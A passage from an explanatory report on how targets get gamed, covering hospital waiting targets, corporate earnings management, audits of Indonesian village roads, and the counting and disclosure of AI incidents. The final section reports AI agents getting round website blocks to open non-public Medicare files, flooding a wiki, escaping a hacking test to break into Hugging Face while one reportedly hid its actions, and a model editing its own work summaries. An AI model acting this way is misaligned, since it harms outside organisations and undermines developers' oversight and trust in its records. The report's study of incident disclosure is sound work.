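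The panel's finding is good evidence that BP misread the figure. It is weaker evidence that pressure on the injury rate drew money or attention away from maintenance, because a company can neglect maintenance for other reasons, such as saving money. A relaxed attitude to targets would not have been enough either, because a company can learn from missed targets only for results that somebody measures. Hansard (2004), the record of debates in the British Parliament, includes an account of BP's chief executive, Lord Browne, telling MPs that it is often very good to miss a target, provided you know why and learn from it.

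### Studies that looked for harm in English hospitals

Bristol and Texas City became known because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often targets do harm. Much of the political debate about the four-hour emergency target also relied on individual cases. In Hansard's *health care targets*, the Conservative politician Liam Fox cites ambulances queuing outside A&E in Oxford. Some researchers instead looked for such effects across many hospitals.

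Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, examined whether hospitals had met the four-hour target by neglecting other work or by gaming it. They found large improvements in waiting times and no evidence of the harms critics had predicted. Those predictions were reasonable, since the target measured only speed.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2010) examines a different English target, the waiting time for planned treatment. The researchers compared England with Scotland, which did not put the same pressure on its hospitals. This helps to separate the effect of the target from changes in both countries. Waits fell in England, and the researchers found no sign that hospitals had moved effort away from less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health.

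*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018) estimated the effects of the four-hour target from the unusual number of patients who left A&E just before the limit. Doctors admitted more patients to hospital than they otherwise would have, which looks like the target distorting medical decisions, but mortality among the affected patients fell. Without the mortality data, someone who saw the peak at four hours and the extra admissions might have concluded that the target was harming patients.

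The three studies are better evidence of these targets' typical effect than the Bristol case is. But they don't rule out harm to some patients, because an average can improve while some patients do worse. If a target prevents three deaths for every 10,000 patients through faster treatment but causes one other death, mortality still falls. Studies that rely on hospital records may also miss harm that occurs before the record starts, such as during a long wait in an ambulance.

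If a companion measure has not worsened, and it covers the losses that staff thought most likely, a manager has a reason to keep the target. When a target saves lives overall but harms a known group, it is usually better to protect that group, for example by measuring waits in ambulances, than to abolish the target.

### When the target was meant to move effort

People who set a target sometimes want effort moved away from other work. Peter Neyroud, then chief constable of Thames Valley Police, told MPs that robbery in his area had been high and rising and that a national target had energised his force to reduce it. Some officers presumably spent less time on other crimes as a result. If those crimes were less serious, the shift was a success rather than a harm, even if broader measurement showed the lost hours.

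In the multitask model, a bonus is worthwhile if the extra counted work is worth more than the work it displaces. The Bristol target seems not to have met this condition for many of the patients it affected. HSSIB concluded that, within eye care, follow-up patients with glaucoma are at the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss, so the appointments that clinics cancelled were often more urgent than the ones they added.

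Supporters of school tests similarly argue that a shift in teaching is intended, since teachers should concentrate on a test if it covers the right material. The results from the unnamed district count against this because the gains did not carry over to another maths test. Teachers who had concentrated on maths in general should have raised scores on both.

Whoever sets a target can avoid later arguments about intentions by writing down in advance how much loss they would accept and for whom. An ambulance service might accept less urgent patients waiting up to five minutes longer on average, but decide that nobody with a suspected broken hip should wait more than an hour. If waits exceed those limits, the service can't claim that the loss was part of the plan.

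### When companion measures become targets

A common objection to companion measures is that people will put pressure on those too. An eye clinic with targets for both new and follow-up patients may neglect the quality of both kinds of appointment, and adding a quality score will only shift the neglect elsewhere. Manheim accepts much of this, warning that designers have to work out how people could game each new metric.

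He still thinks adding measures can help, even rough ones. If a school's score depends only on reading and arithmetic, the school is under pressure to drop science, art and physical education. Giving those subjects even a small weight reduces that pressure. But extra tests take up teaching time, and they add no protection if all of them can be gamed in the same way, such as by giving pupils the answers.

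Manheim's other proposals make a measure harder to target. The simplest is secrecy, since nobody can game a metric they don't know about. Secrecy works best the first time, because people learn from the rewards what is being measured. Texas published its test questions and wrote new ones every year, but it kept the format and content very similar, and there was still a large gap between results on the state test and on NAEP. Hiding the questions does little if teachers can predict what kind they will be.

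Officials can also choose the measures, or how much each one counts, after the work is over. This protects against gaming but delays feedback and gives the officials room for favouritism. Manheim suggests limiting the choice to some parts of the score and having somebody who isn't directly involved make it.

Choosing measures at random removes the opportunity for favouritism, but a measure that appears only occasionally has less influence on behaviour. Suppose a school has 20 teaching hours for four subjects, cares only about its expected reward, and gets marks in each subject that grow with the square root of the hours. If officials test only maths, the school will teach only maths. If they also test one of the other three subjects, chosen at random after the teaching has finished, each of those subjects has a third of the weight of maths. With square-root returns, the best division gives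 each subject hours in proportion to the square of its weight, so the school teaches 15 hours of maths and only an hour and 40 minutes of each other subject. To get equal hours, officials would have to make the random test worth three times as much as the maths test.

Choosing measures at random can seem unfair, because a school that neglected music might go unnoticed while one that neglected history is caught. This unfairness matters more when jobs depend on the result than when the result only prompts a conversation.

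The most reliable way to protect a companion measure may be to make it unsuitable for rewards. Manheim describes a reading check for young children in England that was introduced to find those at risk of reading difficulties but came to be used to judge schools. A promise not to use a measure as a target is easy to break. NAEP has a stronger safeguard, because each pupil answers only a sample of the questions and nobody calculates results for individual pupils or schools, so there is no school score to reward. An organisation can copy this by measuring a random sample across all its sites, large enough to show a trend but too small to rank the sites. It would then need another method to find out which sites have problems.

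### Expert inspection and weaker rewards

An organisation can also send experts to look at the work itself, or reduce the reward tied to the indicator. The table compares these with the other options.

| Option | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Companion measures | Another set of records to collect | Staff neglect whatever all the measures omit |
| A second test without stakes | Time for people to take it, and skill to design it | A gap may reflect different content rather than neglect |
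| Unannounced or rotating measures | Delayed feedback and a sense of unfairness | People learn to predict them, or rare ones have little influence |
| Expert inspection | Skilled people's time | Inspectors see few cases, and people try to win their favour |
| Weaker rewards | Some of the real improvement | Reputation still puts pressure on the figure |

Expert inspection can find problems that nobody listed beforehand. HSSIB's investigators followed the care of the woman with glaucoma through seven eye doctors. One doctor had recorded a referral for surgery, but the investigators found no evidence that anyone had made it. They also found that some doctors, especially locums, trainees and those who didn't specialise in glaucoma, booked unnecessary follow-up appointments out of caution, which left fewer for others. A measure of delays would have shown that patients were waiting but not why.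 But one patient's case can't show how common these problems were, so an inspection is most useful after a companion measure has shown where to look. In a comparison that Bevan and Hood borrow, a measure used this way is a tin opener, which only reveals that something needs investigating, rather than a dial, which gives a reading.

Weaker rewards reduce the pressure behind both harms, and Manheim suggests using some metrics only for feedback, for example to find the best performers so that they can help the others. The drawback is that people may lose the focus that targets give their work. The chair of the parliamentary committee that heard about Bristol said this was why virtually none of its witnesses wanted to abolish targets. Harrad did not think targets were bad in themselves, but complained that the government had introduced them without extra resources.

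Replacing a reward with a limit can also backfire. Manheim cites an argument about airlines, which face a legal maximum on crews' working hours. Having to measure those hours gave airlines a reason to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, and some crews may now be more tired than before the rule. The limit would need a companion measure, such as crews' reports of fatigue.

The choice therefore depends on whether anybody can measure the work at risk. If a clinic can count overdue follow-ups, it can keep a strong new-patient target and watch both figures. Some work, such as listening to patients, is hard to measure and easy to fake in front of an inspector. In that case, a weaker reward is probably safer than another indicator.

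## What happens when only one defence is used

Audits and broader measurement both cost money, so an organisation may pay for only one. If it chooses audits, pressure may instead distort work that isn't counted, as it did for the safety worker with a threshold target. If it chooses extra measures, it may collect more figures that nobody checks. The best-known evidence on the first risk comes from company accounts, and the clearest from an experiment on village roads in Indonesia.

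### Two ways to raise a company's profit

A company's profit for a year usually differs from the cash it took in. If it sells goods in December and the customers pay in February, the sale counts towards this year's profit, less an estimate of the bills that customers will never pay. Accountants call the gap between profit and cash flow accruals, and many accruals depend on such estimates. If a company has sold £10 million of goods on credit and its managers lower their estimate of unpaid bills from 5% to 3%, this year's profit rises by £200,000, though nothing about the business has changed.

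The managers could also gain £200,000 by putting off maintenance, and the figure would still be true. Researchers call changing the estimate "accrual-based earnings management" and delaying the maintenance "real earnings management". Other real methods include offering discounts to bring sales forward and making more goods than the company needs, which spreads the factory's fixed costs over more units and lowers the reported cost of each one sold.

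An auditor can question an estimate of unpaid bills but has little standing to object to a maintenance schedule. If managers remain under the same pressure to report a good profit, stricter auditing should therefore lead them to distort estimates less and real decisions, such as when to do maintenance, more.

### Company accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron. The Act required chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' accounts. In *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007) compared accounts from before and after the Act, using 87,217 yearly observations of 8,157 companies outside finance from 1987 to 2005.

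Nobody outside a company can see which accruals its managers adjusted, so the researchers had to estimate the adjustments. For each industry and year, they predicted a company's accruals from its size, sales growth, and property and equipment, and called the remainder discretionary. They used the size of the remainder, whether positive or negative, because an adjustment that raises one year's profit tends to lower the next year's. They made similar predictions for operating cash flow, production costs, and discretionary spending such as advertising and research. Unusually high production costs or unusually low discretionary spending suggest real earnings management.

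Discretionary accruals averaged 11% of a company's assets. They rose over the whole period, with a jump in 2000 and 2001. After the Act, accruals were 1.5 percentage points below their long-run trend, production costs were 3.2 points above trend, and discretionary spending was 1.1 points below, all measured as a share of assets.

The researchers also looked at companies that had narrowly reached a target and were therefore more likely to have managed their profits. For these companies, they used an index that combines the three measures of real activity.

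| Companies that narrowly... | Discretionary accruals, before and after the Act | Index of real earnings management, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| avoided a loss | 7.3% and 5.2% of assets | −0.114 and 0.010 |
| matched or beat last year's profit | 4.8% and 2.9% | −0.103 and 0.004 |
| met analysts' forecasts, by a cent per share or less | 3.2% and 2.4% | −0.087 and −0.034 |

The index is less convincing evidence than the separate results for production costs and spending. The researchers describe it as a plain sum of the three measures, so a company that cuts its research budget gets a lower score, even though such a cut is a form of real earnings management. The way the index is built may also explain why it was above its trend in 2000 and 2001, since discretionary spending was unusually high in those years and production costs were not clearly different from normal. The early rise therefore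 may not mean that the shift began before the Act.

The Act applied to the whole sample at once, so there was no comparison group. Investors, auditors and regulators became more watchful after the scandals, and managers may have become more careful about publicity. Cohen and colleagues don't credit the Act alone, and say their analysis can't show whether total earnings management rose or fell.

### What finance executives said they would do

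Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed financial executives, mostly finance chiefs, at 401 companies. They asked what the company might do, within accounting rules, if it seemed likely to miss its earnings target near the end of a quarter. About 80% said it might cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising or maintenance, and 55% said it might delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. By contrast, 28% said it might draw on reserves, and 8% said it might alter accounting assumptions.

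Another question described a project that would return 16% at a company whose capital cost 12%. On average, respondents put the chance of going ahead at 80% if the company would still meet analysts' forecasts, but at 59% if the project would make it miss them by ten cents a share.

One finance chief said in an interview that auditors can second-guess accounting policies but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. The substitution argument depends on this mechanism. However, only about 10% of the executives responded, and so soon after Enron they may have been more willing to admit to cutting maintenance than to adjusting an estimate. The preference for managing earnings through operating decisions may also be older than the Act, because Graham and colleagues cite a 1990 survey in which managers already considered this the more ethical method.

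*The Switch Up* (Cunningham, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) provides a more targeted test, using the letters that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, sends to companies when it has questions about their filings. It reports that companies that received letters reduced accrual-based management and, on average, switched to real earnings management. The switch was weaker where large institutions held more of the shares. A national scandal is less likely to explain this result because the letters go to individual companies, though the SEC doesn't choose the recipients at random.

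### Later studies disagree

Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, repeated the analysis by Cohen and colleagues with different samples, models and definitions, and extended it beyond 2005. They supported many of the original conclusions, but the replication had mixed success. Whether accrual-based management fell and real management rose depended on some of the design choices. The tendency for one to replace the other was also weaker after the Act, and they caution against assuming that companies treat the two as substitutes.

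The weaker link casts some doubt on the claim that stricter checks push managers into changing real decisions instead, because the Act should have given them more reason to switch. Some of the original link may also be arithmetic, because accruals are profit minus cash flow. A company with unusually high cash flow and ordinary profits will have low accruals whatever its managers intended.

Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Kose (2021), in *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, dispute the shift more directly. Using data from 1996 to 2018, they found that both kinds of earnings management fell soon after the new regulations. Real earnings management stayed lower, but accrual-based management eventually returned to its earlier level. If they are right, stricter rules didn't drive companies into worse decisions, and the improvement in their accounting didn't last.

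The studies therefore leave real doubt about whether the Act caused a shift at all. Manipulating real decisions could also do more damage than the accounting manipulation it replaced. *The Economic Effects of Earnings Management Pre- and Post-SOX* accepts that the shift happened and estimates that it destroyed value at the average company. A manager who tightens audits has good reason to watch for neglected work, but the accounting evidence is too mixed to justify skipping the audits.

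### Estimates are not false entries

A larger problem with the comparison to safety indicators is that many accounting estimates are lawful judgements. Two honest accountants could disagree about whether 3% or 5% of customers will fail to pay, and no recount at the time would show which was right. A manager who picks the more flattering estimate within that range has not clearly misreported, whereas one who records a sale that never took place has.

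Discretionary accruals can reflect both honest accounting and false reporting. When Cohen and colleagues examined 12 companies with very large discretionary accruals, more than half had large write-offs or restructuring charges, and the others had merger costs or fast growth in unpaid bills and stock. These can all be honest. The measure also picked up fraud, because all but one of the companies involved in the scandals were among those with the largest discretionary accruals. The 169 finance chiefs surveyed in *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2012) attributed about half of the quality of earnings to factors outside managers' discretion. A fall in discretionary accruals therefore doesn't measure how much false reporting has stopped.

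A company that underestimates how many bills its customers will leave unpaid this year will have to record the losses later, which makes the next target harder to reach. But staff who leave an incident out of a safety log may never have to record it. They can therefore go on omitting incidents for longer than a company can go on making flattering estimates, so audits may be more useful for safety indicators than for accounting estimates.

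### Audits of village roads in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested audits of records that officials could falsify, in 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A national programme gave a typical village about $8,800 and required it to account for all the money. Officials could steal some of it by billing for more rock than they bought, or by claiming wages for work that villagers had done unpaid.

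Olken randomly selected groups of villages and told them, before building began, that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%. Auditors would read their findings aloud at a village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but officials risked public embarrassment and perhaps losing the next election.

After construction, Olken's engineers dug ten sample holes in each road to measure the materials, while other researchers asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand and rock is always lost during building, so the team also built four short test roads to measure the loss. The missing money was the gap between the village's reported spending and this independent estimate of the road's cost.

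In villages with the usual chance of an audit, 27.7% of reported spending on the main items in the road was missing, compared with 19.2% in villages certain of one. Other ways of calculating the difference gave between about five and nine percentage points, and Olken settled on about eight. Nearly a fifth of the money was still missing where an audit was certain. The auditors found at least one fault in 90% of villages, but most were missing receipts and skipped procedures, which don't prove theft.

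The auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. About 30% of the surveyed households had paid work on the project. Compared with other households, relatives of the project's head were 14 percentage points more likely to have such work in audited villages than in unaudited ones, and the difference for relatives of village officials was eight points. If officials were favouring their families, this is distorted behaviour, because the payroll was accurate but the purpose of the programme suffered.

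Another, innocent explanation is that officials who expected an audit may have wanted workers they could trust. If so, people with many social connections in the village should also have got more work, but Olken found no clear sign of this. Relatives of village officials were also more likely to have the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken regards this evidence as suggestive rather than definitive.

The favours did not cancel the benefit of the audits. A relative who gets a job still works on the road, whereas stolen rock adds nothing to it. Olken calculated that the audits were worth their cost. Average pollution also fell in the Gujarat experiment when auditors became more accurate. Stricter checking can therefore move some of the pressure elsewhere and still leave people better off.

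### More measures without audits

Olken also tested closer scrutiny by villagers. He chose the villages for this separately from the audits. In some villages, he sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. In others, he added anonymous comment forms, which researchers summarised at the meetings.

Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned around 140 completed forms per meeting. But the share of money missing fell by only two or three percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The comments were slightly more positive than negative on average, although about a quarter of the money was missing across all the villages. Meetings rarely led to serious action, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

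The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials made up most of the spending. Olken suspects that villagers came to defend their own wages but had little reason to fight for a thicker layer of rock, which would benefit everybody a little. People who supply extra information may not check the parts that matter most.

This is only a rough parallel to companion measures, because the forms collected opinions and nobody's pay depended on them. A more general problem is that each new measure needs checking too. If an organisation adds four companion measures and spreads 300 checks across all five figures, each figure gets 60. If every check comes back clean, the highest plausible error rate for each figure is 5%, compared with 1% if all 300 checks had gone to one figure. If the organisation doesn't check the new figures at all, it can't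 set any such limit on their error rates.

A companion measure can be worse than none if nobody checks its accuracy. Suppose an eye clinic is judged on waits for new patients and on delays to follow-up appointments, and its staff record some overdue follow-up patients as seen on time. Managers will take the follow-up figures as proof that the target for new patients has done no harm, and will have less reason to look for patients who are losing their sight.

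### How to divide a checking budget

False records can attract more attention than neglected work because somebody is clearly to blame for them. But *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2006) concluded that companies destroyed more value by legally chasing earnings targets than investors lost in the high-profile frauds of the time. That may not hold for hospitals or safety teams, so an organisation should estimate both kinds of harm before it divides its budget.

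Suppose an eye clinic can make 300 checks. It can use each one either to compare a new patient's recorded wait with the original evidence or to find out whether a randomly chosen follow-up patient got timely care. The clinic has 10,000 waiting-time records and 20,000 follow-up patients, and it considers neglecting a patient twice as bad as a false record. Counting a false record as 1, the stakes are 10,000 for false records and 40,000 for neglect.

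If n checks find nothing wrong, up to 3/n of the cases could still be bad, so the remaining harm could be as much as 3/n times the stakes. The table measures harm by the number of false records.

| Records checked | Patients checked | Possible harm from false records | Possible harm from neglect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 40,000 | 40,100 |
| 150 | 150 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 200 | 300 | 600 | 900 |
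| 60 | 240 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The rule is to divide the checks in proportion to the square roots of the stakes. Here the stakes are in the ratio 1 to 4, so the checks should be split 1 to 2, or 100 and 200. At that split, one more check of either kind would reduce the possible harm by about the same amount, so moving checks between the two can't reduce the total.

Giving both defences a share matters much more than the exact ratio. An even split is only slightly worse than the best one, but spending everything on records leaves the clinic no limit on neglect. Rough guesses about the stakes are therefore good enough. If the two stakes turned out to be equal, the 100 and 200 split would leave a possible harm of 450, compared with 400 for the best split.

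If one kind of check costs more, the organisation should divide each stake by the cost of that kind of check before taking the square root. When following up a patient costs four times as much as checking a record, the clinic should do equal numbers of each, and the money for 300 record checks would pay for 60 of each.

These figures show what could still be wrong when checks have found no problems. Once checks find problems, more of the budget should go to the harm they have found.

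An organisation should record the state of work the indicator does not count before it tightens its audits, just as it should before it sets a target. If that work then gets worse, the organisation would do better to lower the threshold, hire more people or reduce the reward than to relax the audits, which would only let staff go back to false entries.

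## Incident counts and disclosures for deployed AI systems

A count of AI incidents goes through the same steps as a count of burglaries, but the developer often controls every step after the event, because it stores the logs, employs the people who review them and chooses what to publish. An honest recount requires a written rule for what counts as an incident and, ideally, a record that the developer doesn't control. AI incident data often lacks one or both.

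### Where an outsider could recount

Two public databases count AI incidents around the world, but their totals are not comparable because they count different things. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the AI Incident Database, a research project, contained 1,140 incidents in 2025. A mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, was adding about 330 incident reports a month, enough to pass that total in under four months. Both figures could be accurate. The AI Incident Database also draws on media coverage, so its total can rise because journalists pay more attention.

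Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 AI incidents involving privacy and ethics and found that both developers and users reported too little.

Outsiders can sometimes do the counting themselves. In September 2026, researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The researchers could count the posts because the wiki kept its own records, but many AI incidents leave no such trace.

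| What the AI system does | Who could notice | Record outside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into another organisation's server | The server's owner | The server's logs |
| Posts on a public website | Anybody who reads the site | The site's edit history |
| Hits a pedestrian while driving | Witnesses, police, hospital staff | Police and medical records |
| Gives a user dangerous advice | The user or their family | The user's copy of the conversation |
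| Hides a mistake during an internal test | The developer's staff | Usually none |

### Incidents missing from company filings

Companies listed on US stock markets have to file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, as well as reports of major events. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, examined how often AI incidents appear in these filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, and could match 307 of them to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's filings from the following 12 months.

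| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of the 307 incidents, but their share doesn't explain the lack of specific disclosures. When the researchers excluded the five companies with the most incidents, 92.5% of the remaining 53 incidents still had no specific disclosure.

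The researchers also checked for missed disclosures by reading every relevant filing in full for 40 of the incidents they had classed as undisclosed. They found none and concluded that they had missed at most about 7%. That limit is too low for most of the sample. Half of the 40 came from the 22 incidents with nothing related in the filings, so only 20 came from the much larger group with general language. Finding no errors in 20 checks is consistent with an error rate of up to 14% in that group, or about 39 incidents. Even at that rate, about 85% of the 307 incidents would have gone undisclosed.

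None of this shows that a company gave a false count. US securities law requires companies to disclose material information, meaning information that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. The companies did not have to list every AI incident, and Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an omission doesn't imply a breach of the law. The few disclosures mostly concerned incidents that cost a lot of money or led to legal proceedings, including losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' driverless-car subsidiary, Cruise. An incident can badly hurt one person and cost a large company almost nothing. Companies disclosed two of the 42 most severe incidents and four of the 215 least severe, but seven disclosures in total are too few to show whether severity affects disclosure.

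Companies that applied the securities rules faithfully might therefore make the same filings, so it would be a mistake to read the filings as a record of how often AI systems cause harm. Leaving out an incident is misreporting when a rule requires the company to report it, or when the company publishes a total that should include it. A company that publishes nothing has made no claim that a recount could disprove, unlike one that announces "no serious incidents last year".

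A clearer rule would make more of these omissions checkable. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, such as systematic model failures and errors that require a company to compensate or assist many customers. Companies would still have to judge which failures are systematic.

### Cruise's false report

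On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Federal rules required Cruise to report such crashes to the US road-safety regulator. Its initial report covered the collision but left out the dragging, which staff already knew about. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

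Cruise had reported this crash, so a count of crashes would have been accurate. But its description of the crash was false, which would have affected any figure that depended on how serious each crash was. Prosecutors could prove the falsehood because a rule required the company to describe what had happened and the car's video showed the dragging.

The motive for the omission was harder to establish. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that the evidence did not show staff trying to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to officials, among other things. Staff had intended to show officials the video without explaining it, but connection problems interfered. Cruise was under strong pressure to make the crash look less serious because it needed regulators' permission to keep its cars on the road. The report was false whether or not that pressure caused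 the omission.

### An AI agent in a Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 (19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent got round the blocks on a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

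Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released in November.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks in | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the site | 83 |
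| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw in the site | 88 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days between the break-in and OpenAI's email giving notice uses the American date for the break-in and the Australian date for the email. Using either country's dates for both gives 83. The difference is trivial, but even a simple interval needs a rule for which dates to use.

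OpenAI apparently didn't know about the break-in during the 54 days before 12 August. It found the activity in a review of billions of evaluation and training runs, which it began after its agents had attacked another company in July. The delay is evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was too weak to catch an agent breaking into a government website, not that OpenAI concealed the incident, since a company can't report what it hasn't detected. Pressure could have contributed, because a company that suffers for every incident it finds has less reason to look. However, Services Australia had every reason to notice an intruder on its own server, and it missed the break-in too. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted the investigation to find out why.

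The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI knew about the break-in by then. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays the company's explanation that it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account. OpenAI now says that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The explanation is plausible, because early accounts of a break-in are often wrong, but the email OpenAI sent was only five paragraphs long and offered to provide supporting evidence later. It could probably have sent something similar in August.

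OpenAI also faced pressure to stay quiet. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders kept the wiki episode hidden while they dealt with the fallout from the July attack. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said that Altman had not mentioned the Medicare break-in, though Altman may not have known about it.

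The 29-day delay could reflect either caution or fear. One test is to compare it with how quickly OpenAI reports security flaws that its staff find in other people's software, since those reports don't embarrass OpenAI. If they usually go out within days, thoroughness is a weaker explanation for the delay. Internal messages about when to notify Australia would be better evidence.

The government was responsible for the remaining two weeks, after the email arrived. OpenAI had written to an inbox meant for tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. OpenAI presented the matter as a security vulnerability, and staff at first treated it as a possible flaw to verify rather than a break-in that had already happened. Under OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, its staff should report flaws in other people's systems through the owner's reporting channel, which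 might explain the choice of inbox. It took nine days for the prime minister's office to hear of the break-in.

It's also unclear how many incidents to count. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles describing the agent's visits to three other government sites as "entirely normal". In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for unauthorised access to government "websites", in the plural, and the later timeline includes the failed attempt at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Counting only successful break-ins might give one incident, while counting every attempt to get round a restriction would give at least two.

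White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament and described new controls on the company's agents. In response to the breach, the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### What developers have to report

The July attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, with some of their safeguards reduced. According to OpenAI, the models communicated through unauthorised channels, got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, notes that OpenAI notified the EU, while California officials said the attack did not meet the state's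 threshold for mandatory reporting.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 days for serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours |

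The EU code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it. Under California's law, an incident is critical if somebody dies or is injured because a model was stolen or its developer lost control of it. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model deceiving its developer to get round its controls counts too, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

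Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, which helps to explain the officials' view. The part about deception is more open to dispute, because at least one agent reportedly tried to hide what it was doing. If officials applied the law correctly, a Californian count of critical incidents could leave out the attack and still be accurate, but it would be a poor measure of how often AI agents break into other companies.

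All three deadlines start only once the developer has learned of the incident. Suppose one developer checks its logs every day, finds a break-in within a day and reports it six days later, missing the EU's five-day deadline. Another checks its logs every two months and reports whatever it finds within four days. It always meets the deadline, though some victims may not find out for more than 60 days. A regulator that looked only at compliance with the deadline would prefer the second developer. A good additional measure is the time between an incident and its discovery, which was up to 54 days for the Medicare break-in.

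### OpenAI's own deadlines

On 16 September 2026, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents in which its models act against their instructions or its intentions. In a post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*, it admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case needs little further work and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations have no fixed deadline.

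The cases that matter most to outsiders have no deadline. Varghese's *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* reports that, according to OpenAI, the Hugging Face attack would have been a large investigation. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* adds that cases affecting other organisations go on this slower track, though OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. OpenAI has good reason not to rush, since publishing a flaw before its owner has fixed it helps attackers. But if anybody judges OpenAI by the share of reports it publishes on time, it will have an incentive to treat awkward cases as large investigations. Outsiders could watch for this if OpenAI published the number of open cases on each track and how long each had been open.

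Six reports accompanied the new rules, and none concerned the Medicare break-in. OpenAI said the reports were individual examples and not a guide to how often such behaviour occurs, so the omission does not make a count false. They would be hard to use as a count anyway. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that in one case the company had found 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, so six reports can describe at least 32 events.

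The dates are ambiguous too. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour observed in the previous six months, but The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one of them to October 2025. Both can be right if OpenAI noticed the behaviour months after it happened. An annual incident count would have to specify whether it used the date the behaviour happened or the date it was noticed, or a developer could assign incidents to whichever year suited it.

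### Near misses, preserved data and safe harbour

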